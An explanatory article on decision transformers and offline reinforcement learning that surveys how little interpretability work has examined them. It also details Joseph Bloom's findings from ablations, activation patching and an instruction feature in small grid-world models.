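# Why offline reinforcement-learning sequence models receive little interpretability attention

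## What an offline reinforcement-learning sequence model is

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards, which are numbers that score how well its actions turned out. Most such systems learn by trial and error. An offline reinforcement-learning sequence model instead learns from a log of past behaviour, laid out as a sequence much like text in a language model, by predicting the next action in it. The best-known example is the decision transformer, from 2021. Researchers who study how trained neural networks work internally have mostly not examined these models, though some argued in 2023 that they are well suited to studying goals and planning.

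### Learning from a fixed log

Picture a program playing a video game. At time step $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, the program takes an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ comes back, and the game moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. Textbooks call this a Markov decision process. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward,

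$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The decision transformer does without it, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 1$.

Reinforcement-learning methods differ in where their data comes from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic loop for training an online agent, in which the current policy acts, an algorithm updates it from the results, and the updated policy acts again. Some online methods also reuse old experience from a buffer, but each new policy still adds to it. In offline reinforcement learning, somebody collects the dataset once, using a policy or mixture of policies that may be unknown, and the learner has no contact with the environment until training is over. This is attractive in medicine or driving,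 where trial and error can be expensive or deadly.

The price is that the learner can never try an action to see what would have happened. Conventional methods suffer badly from this. Many of them learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, by pulling each estimate towards the reward received plus the best estimate one step later:

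$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a).$$

If the value estimate is too high for an action that never appears in the log, no new experience corrects it, and taking the maximum over actions tends to select such overestimates. Offline methods of this family therefore add restraints, such as keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour or lowering uncertain value estimates. The decision transformer does not use a value function.

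### How the decision transformer works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, took the architecture behind the GPT language models and trained it on trajectories. Their main change to the data was to replace each reward with the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

They did this because they wanted to generate actions from a desired future return, and past rewards are no help with that. A trajectory then becomes a sequence with three tokens per time step, always in the order return-to-go, state, action:

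$$\tau = (\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T).$$

Suppose an episode lasted three steps and brought rewards of 2, 0 and 5. The returns-to-go are $2+0+5=7$, then $0+5=5$, then $5$. The training sequence is

$$(7,\; s_1,\; a_1,\; 5,\; s_2,\; a_2,\; 5,\; s_3,\; a_3).$$

A separate learned linear layer for each kind of token turns these entries into vectors of equal length (images go through a convolutional encoder first). The network then adds a learned vector for the time step, which is the same for all three tokens of that step. It takes in the last $K$ steps, or at most $3K$ tokens.

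The tokens then pass through a stack of layers that exchange information between positions by attention. In each layer, every token's vector yields a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The attention output at position $i$ is an average of the values at positions up to and including $i$, with more weight on those whose keys match the query:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\exp\langle q_i, k_j\rangle}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp\langle q_i, k_{j'}\rangle}\, v_j.$$

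The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal. The network predicts each action at the position of the state token just before it, so in the example the prediction of $a_2$ can depend only on $7, s_1, a_1, 5, s_2$. Even so, the return-to-go deliberately gives the network some information about the future during training, since the 5 at step 2 is a sum of rewards that had not yet been received.

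For discrete actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, the loss is the cross-entropy on the recorded actions, averaged over the window:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log p_\theta\big(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{1:t},\, s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1}\big).$$

For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the loss is the mean squared error $\frac{1}{K}\sum_t \lVert a_t - \hat{a}_t\rVert^2$, where $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted action. Neither version favours high returns, so a trajectory that earned 1 counts as much as one that earned 7. The network learns which actions went with which returns.

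The loss also covers only actions. Chen and colleagues found no improvement from predicting states or returns as well, although the Trajectory Transformer, from the same year, does predict states and rewards. *Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the transformer as a policy in Chen and colleagues' model and as a model of the world in the Trajectory Transformer.

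### Requesting a return

At test time there is no recorded future to sum, so the user supplies the first return-to-go. After each action the environment sends back a reward, and the program subtracts it from the running target:

$$\hat{R}_{t+1} = \hat{R}_t - r_t.$$

Recorded returns-to-go obey the same rule, so the sequence keeps the form it had in training. If a user requests 7 and the episode goes as it did in the log, the loop runs like this:

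| Step | Tokens in the input | Action produced | Reward received | Next return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7, s_1$ | $a_1$ | 2 | $7-2=5$ |
| 2 | $7, s_1, a_1, 5, s_2$ | $a_2$ | 0 | $5-0=5$ |
| 3 | $7, s_1, a_1, 5, s_2, a_2, 5, s_3$ | $a_3$ | 5 | $5-5=0$, episode ends |

If the first action brings a reward of 0 instead of 2, the target stays at 7 with two steps left, and perhaps no recorded trajectory earned 7 from there. The network will still produce an action, but the training loss guarantees nothing about which one. The requested return is an input like any other, and nothing in the loop searches for a way to reach it.

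When Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range, the return the model obtained correlated strongly with it on every task they plotted, and matched it almost exactly on the Atari game Pong and two simulated walking tasks. The requested return isn't always a literal target, though. For two other Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, they requested about five times the best return in the data.

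In the same paper, Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of this with a toy problem, finding the shortest path through a graph of 20 nodes. The reward is −1 for every step spent away from the goal, and the training data is 1,000 random walks. The trained model produced paths close to the optimal length, and 15.8% of its paths combined recorded segments in new ways rather than copying a single segment. The model also predicted its own returns-to-go, and a hand-written rule helped it by pushing those predictions towards shorter paths. Chen and colleagues did not use that rule in their other experiments.

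Performance also depends on earlier time steps. When the context was cut from 50 time steps to one, the score on Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, even though each state already contained several recent frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps help the network identify which policy produced the actions, since the log mixes several policies, but they did not test this.

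These networks are small. The version for simulated robots has three layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. The Atari version has six layers and eight heads per layer.

### Behaviour cloning

Removing the return tokens gives behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the recorded actions without returns as input. The example trajectory becomes $(s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, s_3, a_3)$, and the network learns $p_\theta(a_t \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$ with the same loss as before.

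Behaviour cloning and decision transformers differ when the log contains both good and bad behaviour. For example, two recorded episodes might start in the same state, with the driver turning left in one and earning 7, and turning right in the other and earning 1. Behaviour cloning learns to turn left half the time. If it is trained with squared error on a steering angle, it does worse, because the best prediction is the average of the two turns, which is straight ahead. A decision transformer can learn to turn left when the input is 7 and right when it is 1.

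Chen and colleagues made this comparison on Atari, using the same network without the returns. On the simulated robots, their behaviour-cloning baseline was a plain feed-forward network because they found that it outperformed a transformer. Filtered behaviour cloning uses the returns more crudely, by training only on the most successful trajectories, and it was competitive with the decision transformer.

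### The D4RL benchmark

Most of these comparisons use *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of tasks and recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator for testing the trained policy. Decision transformer papers repeatedly use three tasks, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, in which a simulated body has to move forward. Their datasets are named after the source of the recordings. "Medium" data comes from a policy whose training stopped early, at roughly a third of an expert's score. "Medium-replay" data is everything in the training buffer up to that point, and "medium-expert" data combines equal amounts of medium and expert recordings.

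The rest of D4RL is more varied. A ball or a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, a simulated hand hammers a nail or opens a door, and a robot arm works in a kitchen. There are also traffic-control and driving tasks. The mazes test what Fu and colleagues call stitching: given one recorded trip from A to B and another from B to C, can a method get from A to C? Scores follow the formula

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}},$$

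so that 0 means no better than random actions and 100 means roughly as good as an expert.

Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark, although it depends on simulator software that nobody maintains. They regenerated its maze, hand and kitchen datasets on current software. For the locomotion tasks, they made new datasets with stronger experts, whose return on Walker2d is 1.49 times that of D4RL's expert. A score of 100 is therefore harder to reach on the new Walker2d data, and older decision transformer results can't be compared directly with scores on it.

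### Tools for looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its internal components carry out. Researchers developed its methods for transformers mostly on language models, but the methods need little change for the decision transformer because it has the same internal parts.

One of those parts is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) treats it as the natural place to intervene because it is the main channel between layers. At a given layer, the stream contains all the information later layers can use from that position, but this information is mixed together, so finding any one fact in it requires another tool.

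An attention head is a single attention computation within a layer, with its own queries, keys and values. Its attention weights show which tokens it drew on, but not what information it took from them or how that affected the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, cautions that attention patterns are often misleading and that one head may serve several unrelated purposes.

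A probe is a small model trained to predict a given fact, such as the location of an obstacle, from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the activations, but this is only a correlation, and the network may not use the information.

To test whether a network uses a component, researchers can ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average over a dataset and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified, since zero has no special meaning for a network. If the behaviour changes, it depended on the component, but the test does not show which of the many things the component carries was responsible. If the behaviour does not change, the component may still have mattered, because in some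 language models backup heads compensate for much of the effect of removing another head.

Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs a decision transformer on a state with a requested return of 7 and saves its activations, then runs it on the same state with a requested return of 1, but overwrites one activation with the saved copy. If the action shifts towards the one from the 7 run, that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. Copying in the other direction, from the 1 run into the 7 run, tests whether it was necessary. The two tests can give different results, because if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one brings it back but corrupting one changes nothing. Patching also only tests the difference between the chosen inputs, so this pair could locate the parts that respond to the return, but would miss any part that handles the state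 in the same way in both runs.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct activations through a very wide middle layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will match one recognisable feature. The method can find features that nobody thought to probe for, but the reconstruction loses a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, running on activations reconstructed from a dictionary of 16 million units, did only as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even a unit with an obvious meaning is only a candidate feature until an intervention shows that the network's behaviour depends on it.

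## What counts as neglect, and how much work exists

Calling these models neglected could mean that few interpretability studies of them exist, which a literature search can show. It could also mean that few exist compared with how much researchers use and discuss the models, and showing that also requires a measure of this use and discussion. Or it could mean that there are fewer studies than the models deserve, which a count can't show because it depends on what people would learn from the missing studies.

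Why researchers stayed away from these models is also a separate question from whether they were right to. If they stayed away because the convenient software only worked on language models, that would explain the gap but not justify it. They could also have been right by luck, if hardly anyone ever considered these models and the models happen to be poor testbeds for goals and planning.

People decide where to spend their time using research taste, meaning judgement about which problems are worth working on. That judgement can cause neglect, and it can be mistaken. For example, Charlie Steiner commented on *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023), which studies a decision transformer that plays a simple memory game. He called it a cool project but wasn't sure it interested him for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because the model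 was such a toy. Joseph Bloom replied that this depends on whether toy models follow the same rules as larger ones, whether studying them reveals those rules, and whether knowing the rules is valuable. He added that his model had over a million parameters and, like a language model, was a transformer that predicts the next token. That is some reason to expect the findings to carry over to larger models, but neither of them cited a result from a larger model showing whether they do.

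### Where to draw the boundary

The number of studies depends heavily on which models count. The strictest definition includes only return-conditioned models, which are the decision transformer and variants that also take a return as input. Bloom wrote or co-wrote most of the dedicated work on these models, as posts on the forum LessWrong. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom, 2023) examined a one-layer model that has to reach a goal square without hitting moving obstacles. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023) introduced the three-layer model MemoryDT, which Bloom and Jay Bailey then studied further.

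Three other papers examine the internals of return-conditioned models, but not as their main subject, so counting all three as interpretability studies of these models is generous. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) proposes a decision transformer variant for tasks where the agent takes several actions at once, and includes a short section of attention maps. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) uses attention scores to diagnose why the model misses the requested return, with the aim of building one that achieves it. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) is an interpretability paper, but the decision transformer appears only in a side experiment.

 

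A search for "ablation" also finds *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava et al., 2023), which uses the word for comparing the scores of models with different numbers of heads and layers. This comparison helps in choosing a model's size but doesn't show what any one head does, so the table below omits the paper.

A broader class includes every model trained to imitate recorded behaviour, with or without a return. Examples are VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent; Gato, a DeepMind model that performs many different tasks; and vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Bloom's posts give a reason to group these models together. He argued that Gato is no more an agent than GPT-4 is, and called it an agent simulator, the term he also used for his own small models. Victor Levoso, another researcher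 interested in decision transformers, made a similar point about VPT in a comment under Bloom's first post.

Decision transformers should be kept separate from VPT because they take a return-to-go as input and VPT does not. Changing this number switches a decision transformer between succeeding and failing, and Bloom used this to find the parts responsible for each behaviour. However, he found the return token awkward in MemoryDT, where it barely changes during an episode and repeats at every time step. Partly for that reason, he was considering moving to other trajectory models.

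The broadest class adds all sequence models of moves, including those trained on board-game transcripts. The best-known, Othello-GPT, predicts the next move in Othello. These models share the decision transformer's architecture and much of its training, but their data contains no rewards. We may therefore learn a lot about transformers by studying how such a model tracks the board, but very little about goals.

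### The studies

The return-conditioned rows below come from three full-text searches of arXiv and one web search, all in late 2026. The search terms covered decision-transformer interpretability, probing, ablation and sparse autoencoders, and one of the arXiv searches was limited to papers from 2025 onward. The rows for the two broader classes are examples rather than the results of a systematic search, so row counts can't be compared across classes.

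Some of those examples come from other papers' citations. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of VPT, describes earlier work by Joseph and colleagues on the same agent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a study of robot models. Three papers on other subjects cite work on board-game models: *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and *Sparse Transformer* (2026). A date marked "by" in the table is the date of the citing paper. The remaining two examples are *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) and *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026).

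| Class | Date | Study | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-conditioned | Oct 2022 | *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (borderline) | Interpretability scores for a decision transformer's 128 output neurons |
| Return-conditioned | Feb 2023 | Bloom, *Decision Transformer Interpretability* | Attention heads of a one-layer model that avoids obstacles |
| Return-conditioned | May 2023 | Bloom, *GridWorld Agent-Simulator* | Behaviour, attention and first patching tests in MemoryDT |
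| Return-conditioned | Oct 2023 | Bloom and Bailey | How MemoryDT represents the objects it sees |
| Return-conditioned | Feb 2024 | *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (borderline) | How much attention goes to the return tokens |
| Return-conditioned | Jul 2024 | *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation* | Attention maps of a variant with several action tokens |
| Return-conditioned | 2025–2026 | None found | |
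| Imitation | 2023 | Joseph and colleagues, cited in *Interpretability in Action* | Ablation of VPT's attention heads, one at a time |
| Imitation | Jul 2024 | *Interpretability in Action* | Attention and ablation in VPT |
| Imitation | Sep 2025 | *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* | Steering robot models through their internal activations |
| Imitation | 2026 | Study cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* | Sparse autoencoders on robot models |
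| Sequences of moves | By Sep 2025 | Study cited in *Interpreting vision transformers* | Finding circuits in Othello-GPT |
| Sequences of moves | By May 2026 | Study cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | Board-game models as a test of dictionary learning |
| Sequences of moves | May 2026 | *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* | Attention heads in a model of Sudoku-style placements |
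| Sequences of moves | By Oct 2026 | Report cited in *Sparse Transformer* | Sparse autoencoders and board features in Othello-GPT |

Six studies look inside a return-conditioned model, and only three of them had that as their main aim. Bloom contributed to all three, which date from 2023. The searches could have missed work, particularly studies that use other terms, such as "trajectory model" or "explainable reinforcement learning", but the number would still be small unless they missed a great deal.

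The case for neglect is less clear when the field is defined more broadly. Work on robot models was still appearing in 2026, although *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* describes interpretability research in robotics as relatively scarce. Board-game models have been studied enough that researchers use them to test interpretability methods. The claim that few studies exist is therefore well supported for decision transformers, plausible for robot models, and doubtful for sequence models of moves in general.

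### Compared with interest in the models

The decision transformer itself has received plenty of attention. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) report in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that it had over 2,000 citations by June 2025, four years after it appeared. They also list related models, including the Generalized Decision Transformer, the Bootstrapped Transformer and the Q-Transformer.

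Citation counts overstate interest in decision transformers, since many papers cite a well-known method in passing. But even if only one in ten of the citing papers trained a decision transformer, that would be about 200 papers, compared with six that examined one's internals. It is harder to show that this gap is unusually large, because interpretability is a minority interest for most kinds of network. That would require the same ratio for a comparable model, such as a popular type of online agent.

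On LessWrong, a March 2023 post on a maze-solving network, a convolutional online agent, has 336 points, while Bloom's MemoryDT post from May 2023 has 36 and the follow-up with Bailey has 31. This is weak evidence, because votes also reflect who wrote a post and how striking its results are. But it suggests that reinforcement learning itself did not deter readers who cared about goals in small game-playing networks.

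### Nanda's open problems

The idea was also publicised. In December 2022 Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, began publishing a list of 200 open problems for newcomers and others to try. The instalment on reinforcement learning, *200 COP in MI*, includes questions about whether models learn internal representations of goals and whether they form plans.

Problem 8.8 is to analyze a decision transformer using the techniques of transformer circuits, which trace a model's output back through its attention heads and other parts. Nanda suggested starting with a one-layer model trained on a toy task, such as Chen and colleagues' shortest-path problem. He also recommended trying their easiest tasks with a model of only one or two layers.

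Problem 8.9 concerns algorithm distillation, in which a transformer trains on records of other agents learning and can then improve at a new task using only the experience in its context. Nanda proposed training and interpreting such a model, and bet that it could work with fewer layers than the four in the original paper. He rated both problems B to C on a scale where A is easiest and D hardest, but warned that a B in reinforcement learning was probably harder than a B elsewhere.

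He hedged the whole instalment heavily, writing that his expertise was in language models and that these were "fairly uninformed takes". He expected reinforcement-learning systems to be harder to reverse-engineer than ordinary networks. He also thought they were plausibly a bad first project for someone new to the field, because they added complications and had less earlier work to build on. But he told people who were excited about the area not to let him discourage them. After reading this, a newcomer choosing from 200 problems could reasonably have picked a different one.

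Some people took up the suggestions. Levoso reported in the comments that a one-layer decision transformer could be trained successfully on Hopper, and shared code for saving such models. He planned to return to decision transformers, but was looking at algorithm distillation first. The public tracker for Nanda's list has a note from 10 April 2023 that Levoso and others were reimplementing algorithm distillation to study it. In May 2026 this was still the only dated note in *RL interpretability*, the tracker's reinforcement-learning page. People add such notes voluntarily, so the lack of others doesn't prove that nobody else tried.

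Bloom's work fits problem 8.8 closely, but he said it began as his final project on ARENA, a training programme, after Paul Colognese suggested the topic. Bloom also called Nanda's personal endorsement of an early project description a significant factor in his decision to start. He released a code library and an interactive app so that others could train and inspect their own models, and asked for collaborators.

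Money was also available, at least at first. Bloom thanked the Long-Term Future Fund for supporting him, and Bailey received funding to join the project. The fund made many grants of this kind. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count 327 grants paid between January 2022 and April 2023, worth about $12.2 million in total, in *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations*. By 2024 Bloom was working on language models. The references in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) list him and Nanda among the creators of SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

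## What has been found inside these models

### Bloom's obstacle model

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* gives the fullest explanation of how a decision transformer chooses its actions, though only for a very small model. Joseph Bloom used Dynamic Obstacles, a Minigrid grid-world task in which an agent has to reach a green corner square while obstacles move at random. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, and less the longer it takes. Walking into a wall or an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1, and surviving without reaching the goal earns 0. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of squares and can turn left, turn right or move forward.

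The recordings came from an online agent that Bloom trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. He recorded the agent while it was still learning, so the log contains failures as well as successes. He then trained decision transformers of several sizes on this log and picked one with a single layer, two attention heads, 128-dimensional vectors and a context of one time step. Its only inputs are the requested return and the current observation.

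Bloom also removed layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's vectors between computations. This made the network easier to take apart, because each action's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) became a sum of contributions from the network's parts. He mostly looked at the preference for moving forward over turning right:

$$\ell_{\text{forward}} - \ell_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{embedding}} + c_{\text{head 0}} + c_{\text{head 1}} + c_{\text{MLP}}.$$

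Here $\ell$ is a logit and each $c$ is one part's contribution to the difference. The embedding is the vector that enters the layer at the state token. The layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token position separately, after attention. The formula leaves out left turns, but this loses little information because the left and right logits were heavily correlated.

Bloom compared the model's behaviour at three requested returns, using 0.9 for success because the time penalty puts 1 out of reach.

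| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Does not avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

He then ablated the two heads and the MLP one at a time. Without head 1, the model walked into obstacles at a requested return of 0.9. Without head 0, it entered the goal at a requested return of −1, but only when it came from above. When it came from the left, ablating the MLP had this effect instead. Goal avoidance therefore relies on more than one mechanism in this model, even though it looks like a single behaviour from outside. The results were similar whether he replaced the ablated outputs with averages or zeros.

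One commenter already believed that trained behaviours switch on and off with context, but was still surprised by how cleanly the ablations separated them. Bloom was also surprised, and saw no strong reason to expect such clean separation in larger models.

### How it avoids obstacles

The model predicts its action at the state token, so the requested return can affect the action only if an attention head copies information there from the return token. The return token's vector is the requested return multiplied by a fixed learned vector. That learned vector has a dot product of about 1.13 with the forward-minus-right direction, so it favors moving forward.

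Bloom explains obstacle avoidance at positive returns as follows:

1. When the square ahead is empty, head 1 attends to the return token, which favours moving forward.
2. When anything else is ahead, head 1 attends less to the return token and more to the state token, so some of the push forward disappears.
3. What the head copies from the state token lowers the forward logit, and does so more when the object ahead has a high code number, as obstacles do.
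4. The MLP amplifies the head's contribution, which helps it outweigh the forward push that usually comes from the state embedding when there is no wall ahead.

The ablation shows that the model needs head 1 to avoid obstacles. Bloom inferred the steps from the network's weights and did not test each one by intervening on it. The figure of 1.13 is a weak point because it describes the return token's own vector. A head transforms whatever it copies, so the effect on the state token could be larger or smaller.

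### The encoding arithmetic

Minigrid describes every square with code numbers, including one for the type of object and one for its colour. Bloom fed these numbers into the network as they were, which he later called "really dumb". For the square directly in front of the agent, the network had learned to multiply the object number by 0.27 and the colour number by −0.742. The contribution of that square to the forward-over-right preference is therefore

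$$0.27 \times \text{object number} - 0.742 \times \text{colour number}.$$

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | $0.27 - 0 = 0.27$ |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | $0.54 - 3.71 = -3.17$ |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | $1.62 - 1.484 = 0.136$ |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | $2.16 - 0.742 \approx 1.42$ |

The embedding strongly discourages walking into walls because their colour happens to be numbered 5. If that number had been 0, the same weights would have given 0.54, which mildly favours walking into them, although the network would then presumably have learned different weights. For obstacles, the two terms nearly cancel, so avoiding them depends on head 1.

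This may also explain why the model avoids walls when asked for a return of −1, even though walking into a wall would achieve that return just as hitting an obstacle would. The −3.17 enters with the state token, before any head has copied information about the return, so it is the same whatever return the user requests. The recordings could also be part of the reason, if the original agent rarely hit walls.

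The object numbers caused a different problem. An obstacle is encoded as 6 and a goal as 8, so any weight on the object number that steers the agent away from obstacles steers it away from the goal even more strongly. Early versions of the model avoided both, and Bloom fixed this by showing the last step of each episode more often during training.

The usual fix is one-hot encoding, which gives each type of object its own 0-or-1 input. Bloom reported in the comments that he had since replicated the results with a better encoding, and that the new results were mostly similar and a little easier to interpret. So the encoding explains the odd weights and the early goal avoidance, but the broader findings don't seem to depend on it.

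The calculation also covers only one of the 49 squares in view, and many others affect the preference. The goal never leaves its corner and the walls always adjoin each other, so the model can infer what is ahead from other squares. This is partly why Bloom was still unsure about some of the model's details.

### How far to trust the obstacle results

Bloom did not consider any of his analysis "rigorous evidence", and called it a proof of concept. He supported the ablation results with a few example situations rather than a systematic count, and hoped that people using his app would find any counterexamples. He had also adjusted the training to make the model as interpretable as possible, including by continuing long after the loss stopped falling, which he hoped would produce a simpler solution. Models trained only to perform well may be harder to interpret. He thought success on a model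 this small was only weak evidence that the methods would work on more complicated decision transformers.

The model doesn't reliably achieve the return requested. A plot of achieved return against requested return is S-shaped rather than straight. The two roughly match at −1, at 0 and near 1, the values Bloom used for his analysis. The training data contained no returns between −1 and 0. When the requested return is 0.3, the model achieves something closer to 0.8, which was much more common in the training data.

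Bloom's explanation was that a low positive return requires reaching the goal after a precise number of steps, which is hard when obstacles move randomly. A commenter replied that random delays ought to average out. Bloom accepted that this might be true with unlimited data, but suspected that the few examples of low positive returns gave too weak a training signal. The evidence supports three kinds of behaviour better than it supports a smooth range, which matters for the claim that the model simulates agents of varying quality.

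### MemoryDT

Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, has a context of nine time steps, so it can use what the agent saw earlier. According to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, it has three layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers. It keeps layer normalisation and uses one-hot encoding.

The task is Minigrid's Memory environment. An agent starts next to the instruction, which is either a key or a ball. It walks down a corridor to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and earns a reward for going to the matching object. There are only four versions of the task, because the instruction can be either object and the two targets can swap sides. On the best route, the agent sees the instruction only in the first frame.

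Bloom trained an online agent until it reliably solved this, then recorded 24,000 episodes. He ran a third of them at the agent's normal sampling temperature of 1 and the rest at 5, which makes unlikely actions more common. The log therefore mixes competent and erratic behavior from the same agent.

MemoryDT learned a fixed routine. It walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and steps forward, with high confidence at every step. The only real decision is the turn, which goes towards the wrong object when the requested return is 0. When Bloom manually turned the agent the wrong way, the model usually carried on forward, whichever turn it had just predicted.

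Bloom calls the one exception the "look back". When the requested return is about 0.9, the instruction is a key and the key is on the left, the model's probabilities at the junction don't clearly favor one action. If it takes its most likely action each time, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right once more and reaches the key.

This looks like checking a forgotten instruction. But when the requested return is 0, the model in the same situation turns right, towards the wrong object, 88% of the time, which it could hardly do without information about the instruction at the junction. Bloom called this an apparent contradiction that he hoped to explain.

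### Patching MemoryDT

Bloom used the look-back situation to try activation patching. He measured how much of the difference between two runs each patch restored:

$$\text{restored share} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupt}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $d$ is the left logit minus the right logit. A share of 1 means that the patch brings back the whole of the original preference, and 0 means that it does nothing.

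In the original run, $d$ was −0.066, so the model was undecided. Changing the instruction from a key to a ball moved $d$ to −8.275, a strong preference for turning right. The patches showed that information about the instruction went directly from the first frame's token to the current frame's token, where the model predicts its action.

Changing the requested return gave a less clear result. It moved $d$ to −5.096, and the middle layer's MLP restored 0.87 of the difference while the last layer's MLP restored none. Bloom found this weird and wondered whether he had made a mistake. The result could be real, because the middle layer's output can reach the final prediction through the residual stream without passing through the last MLP. He did not run a test to distinguish between these explanations.

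Bloom labels the undecided run as the one with a requested return of 0, but he had reported indecision at about 0.9 and a firm right turn at 0, so the labels are probably swapped. A swap would not change which parts carry the information, but the inconsistency makes the result harder to reproduce.

He was frank that this was mostly "model psychology", meaning the study of behaviour from outside, and that he had no well-understood circuits yet.

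### An instruction feature

In October 2023, Bloom and Bailey looked at how MemoryDT represents what the agent sees. The model has a learned vector for every combination of an item and a position, such as a key at column 2, row 6. It adds up the vectors for everything in view to make the state token:

$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I_t(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c},$$

where $f_{i,j,c}$ is the learned vector for item $c$ at position $(i,j)$, and $I_t(i,j,c)$ is 1 if that item is there at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this design tells the network that a key in one place has anything to do with a key in another.

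Training produced such a connection anyway. At the positions from which the agent can see the instruction, the vectors for keys pointed in similar directions, and the vectors for balls pointed roughly the opposite way. Bloom and Bailey applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction, which they called the instruction feature, accounted for 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls regardless of position. They couldn't interpret the next direction, and suspected the method was at fault because it only finds directions at right angles to each other.

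If this direction, $v$, really encodes the instruction, a simple sum should predict how to deceive the model. The strength of the feature in a frame is

$$\langle O_t, v\rangle = \sum_{i,j,c} I_t(i,j,c)\,\langle f_{i,j,c}, v\rangle.$$

Suppose the key contributes +1 and a ball at either of two other positions contributes −1. Adding both balls gives $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, the same total as a single ball without the key. Bloom and Bailey therefore kept the key in the first frame and added two decoy balls, a combination that never occurs in training.

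The decoys mostly worked, typically producing 80% to 90% of the change in preference that came from actually swapping the instruction, and 92% at best. They fell short at least partly because they did not shift the feature as far as a real swap. About half the time, a single decoy had roughly half the pair's effect, as the sum implies, but in other cases it had almost none. In one version of the task, a decoy key produced 43% of the pair's effect at one position and 3% at the other.

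The decoys might have worked for an unrelated reason, such as confusing the model, so Bloom and Bailey also changed the strength of the instruction feature directly, without adding objects. The model's preference changed much as it had with the decoys. The decoys also worked on a second model with a different type of MLP, trained on the same recordings. These tests make the instruction feature the best-supported finding about the inside of any decision transformer.

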